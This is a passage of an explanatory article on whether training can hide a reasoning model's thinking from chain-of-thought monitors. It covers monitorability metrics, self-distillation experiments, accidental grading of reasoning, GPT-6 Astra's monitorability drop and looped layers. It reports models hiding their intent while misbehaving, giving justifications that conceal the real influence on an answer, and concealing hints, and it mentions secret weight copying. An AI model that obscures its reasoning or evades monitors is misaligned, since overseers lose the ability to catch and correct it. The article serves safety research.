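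All of these tests need three precautions. The problems must be new, so that the model can't recall the answers. The model must be compared with a second one trained on the same questions without pressure to write less, because training on a subject can by itself improve direct answers. The answer must be too short to contain any reasoning.

The last precaution matters in an experiment by Adhinarta and colleagues that comes close to the first test. They studied OPSD, another self-distillation method, on Qwen3 models, whose thinking trace can be turned on or off. The student trains with thinking off. The teacher is the same model, but it has a reference solution in its input and, in the original method, thinking on. The table gives Qwen3-8B's average accuracy on three mathematics competitions, using the best checkpoint from each kind of training.

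| Training | Thinking on | Thinking off |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.1% | 19.3% |
| GRPO with thinking on | 63.7% | 20.9% |
| GRPO with thinking off | 64.3% | 23.7% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 63.0% | 50.0% |
| OPSD, teacher thinks and sees the solution | 65.0% | 33.1% |
| OPSD, teacher thinks but sees no solution | 65.3% | 44.6% |
| OPSD, teacher sees the solution but does not think | 64.6% | 19.5% |

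The rise from 19.3% to 44.6% with thinking off came from the Qwen3 models writing their reasoning in the answer, not from internalizing it. After OPSD with a thinking teacher, their answers with thinking off were 2.7 to 5.8 times as long as before. The models reasoned at length in the answer, and in up to 70% of cases then wrote the marker that closes a thinking section, followed by a clean solution. With a teacher that did not think, answer lengths changed much less and the gain disappeared.

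Training with GRPO with thinking on raised accuracy with thinking off by only 1.6 points, about as much as accuracy varies between runs. The improved reasoning therefore does not seem to carry over to direct answers, at least after 500 training steps on a model of this size.

The comparison with thinking on and off doesn't include SDPO, the method whose short answers led to the suggestion that reasoning had been internalized. A similar test for SDPO would have the original Olmo, a version trained with GRPO and a version trained with SDPO answer new multiple-choice chemistry questions without writing anything first. If the SDPO version improved on the original by clearly more than the GRPO version did, it would probably be doing some of the reasoning it no longer writes as hidden computation.

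## Whether training could move reasoning out of readable text

Deng and colleagues deleted the written steps to make their models faster. Developers of large reasoning models also use written steps for oversight. They run monitors, usually other language models, that read the chain of thought and flag signs of misbehaviour. In 2025, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues found in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* that GPT-4o could effectively monitor o3-mini, a stronger reasoning model.

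Internalization threatens this kind of oversight because it removes the written reasoning while keeping the ability that relied on it. Schulz (2025) proposes that a developer argue a reasoning model is safe by showing that it lacks dangerous abilities when it cannot write out its reasoning, and that a monitor would catch any dangerous ability that depends on written reasoning. If later training moved such an ability into the hidden states, the first claim would become false, and the developer would notice only by testing the model again without its chain of thought.

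A developer could move reasoning out of readable text by deliberately deleting the written steps, by rewarding short outputs to save money, or by rewarding and penalizing what the reasoning says. The evidence for these three causes differs greatly.

### How researchers measure monitorability

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defines monitorability as how well a monitor can predict properties of interest about a model's behaviour. Some of its evaluations add something to the prompt, such as a hint, and check whether the monitor can tell that the addition changed the answer. Others use problems with only a few valid solutions and ask the monitor which steps the model took. The rest ask it to predict something researchers can check independently, such as whether a program cheats its tests.

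The basic score, called g-mean², is

TPR × TNR,

where TPR is the share of true cases that the monitor flags and TNR is the share of other cases that it leaves alone. A monitor that catches 80% of the cheating programs and clears 90% of the honest ones scores 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores 0, because its TNR is 0. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, released most of the datasets and the scoring code.

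On these evaluations, monitors that read the chain of thought did much better in almost every setting than monitors that were given only actions and final outputs. Longer reasoning was also easier to monitor.

A low monitor score does not show that a model reasons in its hidden states. Korbak and colleagues distinguish the necessity to think out loud, when a model cannot do a task without writing, from the propensity to do so when it could manage without. Internalization specifically reduces necessity. If a model that copies a hinted answer stops writing "the user suggests B", the monitor's score falls, but copying B never required that sentence, so the network may be doing the same computation as before.

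### Deleting the steps on purpose

The evidence on deliberately removing written reasoning is the most direct, because researchers tested the same kind of network with and without the removal. But it comes from small models and narrow tasks, and even Mistral 7B kept only part of its accuracy on word problems. No frontier developer seems to have reported doing this to a reasoning model, so any claim about the effect there is an inference.

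Developers have a cost motive for moving reasoning out of readable text, and they may also want to keep the reasoning secret. Competitors can distil a model by training their own on its outputs, and Kahn (2026) writes in a *Fortune* article about the design of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra that obscuring part of the reasoning makes this harder. But a developer can also keep reasoning secret by hiding the text from users. OpenAI did this with its first reasoning model, o1-preview, and could still read the chain of thought itself. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), explains in *An Alien Mind* that the main reason was to protect the text from pressure to supervise it, and that preventing distillation was secondary.

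### Pressure to write less

Length penalties, token limits and training on the shortest correct solutions all push a model to write less. Experiments with these methods have produced much shorter traces but have not established how much of the missing text the models replaced with hidden computation. Korbak and colleagues warn that a length penalty might lead a model to cut important reasoning steps, and OpenAI lists limits on reasoning length as one way reinforcement learning could harm monitorability.

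OpenAI tracked chain-of-thought monitorability over two of its frontier reinforcement-learning runs and found no material decline on average. Scores rose early in training. But on some tasks that the models could do with little reasoning, such as science questions with a hint that gave away the answer, the chain of thought got shorter and monitorability fell. OpenAI cautions that it studied only two runs and does not rule out a decline at much larger scale.

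Training may also be able to remove much of a model's written reasoning before it removes any step the model needs. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, estimated when nine open models had settled on an answer. After each written step, they estimated the probability of the correct answer from the hidden states and counted the model as committed once it passed 0.3. They then checked whether the text had stated the answer by that point. The internal estimate and the text agreed on 61.9% of steps, averaged over seven benchmarks. In 58.0% of the mismatches they detected, the text continued although the internal estimate had stopped changing. Replacing the text of such steps changed final accuracy by 0.2 percentage points, well within chance.

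These numbers are rough. On a true-or-false question, a model that is still undecided could pass the 0.3 threshold. Written reasoning also tended to help most where agreement was lowest, so an early commitment doesn't make all of the text unnecessary. A mismatch also doesn't show that training moved reasoning out of the text. Li and colleagues compared three Qwen2.5 models with versions trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, and found no consistent shift in agreement. It stayed at 72% for the 7-billion-weight model, rose from 50% to 56% at 14 billion and fell from 66% to 56% at 32 billion.

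Text that doesn't help a model reach its answer can still be useful to a monitor, as the hint example shows. Pressure to write less can therefore weaken oversight even if no reasoning has become internal.

A larger model can also match a smaller one while reasoning less in text, because it does more computation for each token it writes. OpenAI trained a family of models whose pretraining compute varied by a factor of 100, then gave them the same reinforcement learning. It could usually replace a large model at low reasoning effort with a smaller one at higher effort, which slightly reduced capability but greatly improved monitorability. OpenAI calls the disadvantage of this substitution a monitorability tax. It trained each model only once, and one of them was well off the trend.

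A developer who saves money by running a large model at low effort loses some readable reasoning, even if nobody trained the model to drop steps. The comparison can't show whether the larger model internalized those steps or never needed them.

### Rewarding or penalizing what the reasoning says

For a question with answer y and reasoning z, the pressures that act through rewards fit into one formula:

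reward = correct(y) − λ · length(z) − μ · penalty(z).

λ is the penalty per token, and the last term is a grader's penalty for the content of the reasoning. In purely outcome-based training, λ and μ are both zero. According to Pachocki, OpenAI relies on chain-of-thought monitoring for this reason. If training rewards only results, the model has no direct incentive to hide a bad intention in its reasoning.

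With a positive μ, a model can lower its penalty by dropping the bad behaviour, describing it differently, or not mentioning it. In 2025, OpenAI reported that strong direct supervision can teach models to hide their intent while they continue to misbehave. This is a serious problem for monitoring, because for many kinds of misbehaviour the intention may be all that a monitor needs to see. But it is weak evidence of internalization, since a network can leave an intention out of the text without doing any long calculation in its hidden states.

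Developers have also applied this pressure by mistake. OpenAI's 2026 report, *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*, describes incidents in which the rewards for some models, though not GPT-5.5, depended on their reasoning. OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability but could not rule out effects harder to measure. An outside reviewer largely agreed, estimating in Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* that OpenAI's evidence removed 80% of the extra concern the news would otherwise have caused.

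Anthropic reported that a technical error had exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function during Claude Mythos's training, according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. The same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. The 8% figure doesn't measure how strongly the reward depended on the exposed text.

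Even a developer who never grades the reasoning may shape it indirectly. Korbak and colleagues point out that the same weights produce the reasoning and the final answer, so training answers to look good can change the reasoning too. Pachocki adds that models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, other AI systems and tools. OpenAI has to supervise many of those messages, which makes it harder to keep that supervision away from the private reasoning.

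OpenAI says it still aims to avoid grading chains of thought during reinforcement learning and is improving its processes to prevent further accidental grading. Korbak and colleagues, who include researchers from several large developers, recommended in 2025 that developers publish monitorability results for each model and use them in training and deployment decisions. For example, a developer might go back to an earlier version of a model if monitorability got worse during training.

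### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a substantial drop in chain-of-thought monitorability compared with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the gap comes from Astra writing shorter reasoning that omits or weakens the evidence a monitor needs, and sometimes writing no reasoning at all. In several environments, the gap largely closed when OpenAI compared sufficiently long reasoning of the same length. Two environments were exceptions. In one, which used health questions with a patient's opinion in the prompt, the opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification. Monitors that saw only the model's actions did better on Astra than on Sol, while monitors that saw everything generally did worse.

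Shorter text could again mean only a weaker habit of writing, but OpenAI also found that Astra can do many more tasks with reasoning switched off. Some of these tasks require an immediate numeric answer, so Astra cannot have moved its reasoning into the reply, as the Qwen3 models did after self-distillation. The UK AI Security Institute measured time horizons on competition mathematics, meaning the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with 50% success. In a single forward pass, Astra's time horizon was 30.9 minutes and Sol's was 3.6. The institute warns that test problems in the training data may have inflated Astra's figure.

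Internalization would produce this kind of increase, but so would other changes. Pachocki attributes the growing ability to work without written reasoning to better pretraining. Astra and Sol are also different networks, so comparing them cannot show whether training moved a step inside the network or Astra never had to write that step. To find out, OpenAI would have to test the same model without written reasoning at several points during reinforcement learning.

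OpenAI's results on controllability come closest to such evidence. Controllability is a model's ability to follow instructions about the form or content of its reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters. For reasoning between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, Astra followed such instructions 60.9% of the time and Sol 16.1%. OpenAI had found that controllability decreased with additional post-training in earlier models, but in Astra it increased during reinforcement learning. OpenAI found that this increase correlated with the increase in Astra's ability without a chain of thought, and is fairly confident that significant direct grading of the reasoning did not cause it. The correlation doesn't establish that reinforcement learning produced both increases, and OpenAI is still investigating the cause.

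OpenAI released Astra anyway, arguing that the model respects security and safety restrictions better than Sol does. OpenAI has no current plans to offer Astra with reasoning switched off. It also says it will not accept a further decline in monitoring beyond a certain limit unless it has new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations.

### Looped layers

Astra may not be a standard transformer throughout. Kahn reports that OpenAI used recurrent depth in part of the network, meaning that some layers process the same token several times before the model writes anything. Running a stack of L layers T times gives an effective depth of L × T. This looping adds depth, unlike internalization, which teaches a network to use the depth it already has.

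Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the reports were true, OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Several other experts worried less about Astra's own reasoning than about the precedent, since competitors might use looping much more heavily. Pachocki replied that monitoring could become harder for reasons unrelated to architecture, and OpenAI researchers said they had limited the looping to keep the reasoning legible. OpenAI is quite confident that architecture does not explain the change in controllability. That statement does not cover the jump in single-pass mathematics, for which extra depth would be an obvious possible explanation.

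Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (October 2026) directly tested the effect of looping in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*. They used Ouro, a family of small open models whose number of loops researchers can change without retraining. The version with 2.6 billion weights has 48 layers and normally runs them four times, for an effective depth of 192. Several tasks gave the model the correct answer as a user's guess, and a monitor had to tell whether the model relied on it.

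The score adjusts for questions the model would have got right without the guess. If the model is right 90% of the time with the guess and 60% without it, the guess accounts for (90 − 60)/90, or a third, of its correct answers. A monitor that flags 20% of the correct answers then scores 0.2 ÷ 0.333 = 0.6, out of a maximum of 1.

When the prompt told the 1.4-billion-weight Ouro to conceal the guess, going from four loops to eight lowered its monitorability score from 77.9% to 41.8% on logic questions, from 40.8% to 23.6% on science and from 54.4% to 43.6% on engineering. Scores did not fall consistently on health and safety questions or on three tasks of another kind. Changes in accuracy did not explain the drops, since their correlation with changes in monitorability was only −0.13 across 32 comparisons. In some examples, the model with more loops left out the guess or presented it as an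 independent check on its own result.

Looped models were not systematically less monitorable than ordinary models matched for size or depth, but the models compared also differed in training data and method. The controlled results come from one family of small models run at up to twice their usual depth, so they are weak evidence about Astra.

### Could ordinary training internalize reasoning by accident?

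The successful experiments suggest that moving reasoning out of readable text would be hard. Deng and colleagues had correct steps for every training problem and trained each multiplication model on a single task, and their method still failed when they removed tokens too fast. Reinforcement learning on outcomes provides no correct steps and has to cover many tasks at once. Networks trained to do steps internally also tend to lose accuracy on unfamiliar inputs. If the same happened to a reasoning model that had started to skip steps, it would get more of its varied training problems wrong, and the lost reward would push it back towards writing its steps out.

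Some of these obstacles are smaller than they look. Tsilivis and colleagues needed no schedule for their counters, because a random mixture of long and short chains worked as well. A reasoning model's own attempts at a question also vary in length, so training that rewards the short correct ones more gets something like that mixture automatically. Liu, Guo and colleagues showed with Llama 2 that a few correct short solutions can be enough to start such a cycle, at least on equations. The same may happen in a large reinforcement-learning run with a length penalty, but nobody seems to have published a test.

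The nearest published result is evidence against this. Adhinarta and colleagues found that reinforcement learning with thinking on hardly improved Qwen3-8B's answers with thinking off. But that was a short run on a fairly small model, and frontier developers train much larger models for much longer.

Training also cannot remove the need for written steps on problems that require more serial computation than the model can do in one pass. Korbak and colleagues base their case for monitoring on this limit, and it still seems to hold for Astra. On tasks hard enough to require written reasoning, OpenAI found no sign that the model could hide that reasoning from a monitor that saw its full output. The limit doesn't guarantee that people can understand what the model writes, though. The UK AI Security Institute found Astra's reasoning generally understandable but more compressed than that of earlier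 models, with more unclear phrases.

How much protection this gives depends on whether dangerous actions need long reasoning. Korbak and colleagues think many of the most severe ones probably do, such as a model secretly copying its own weights to another computer, because they require planning and avoiding detection. They expect exceptions, especially as people trust AI systems with more high-stakes tasks, where a harmful action may take little planning.
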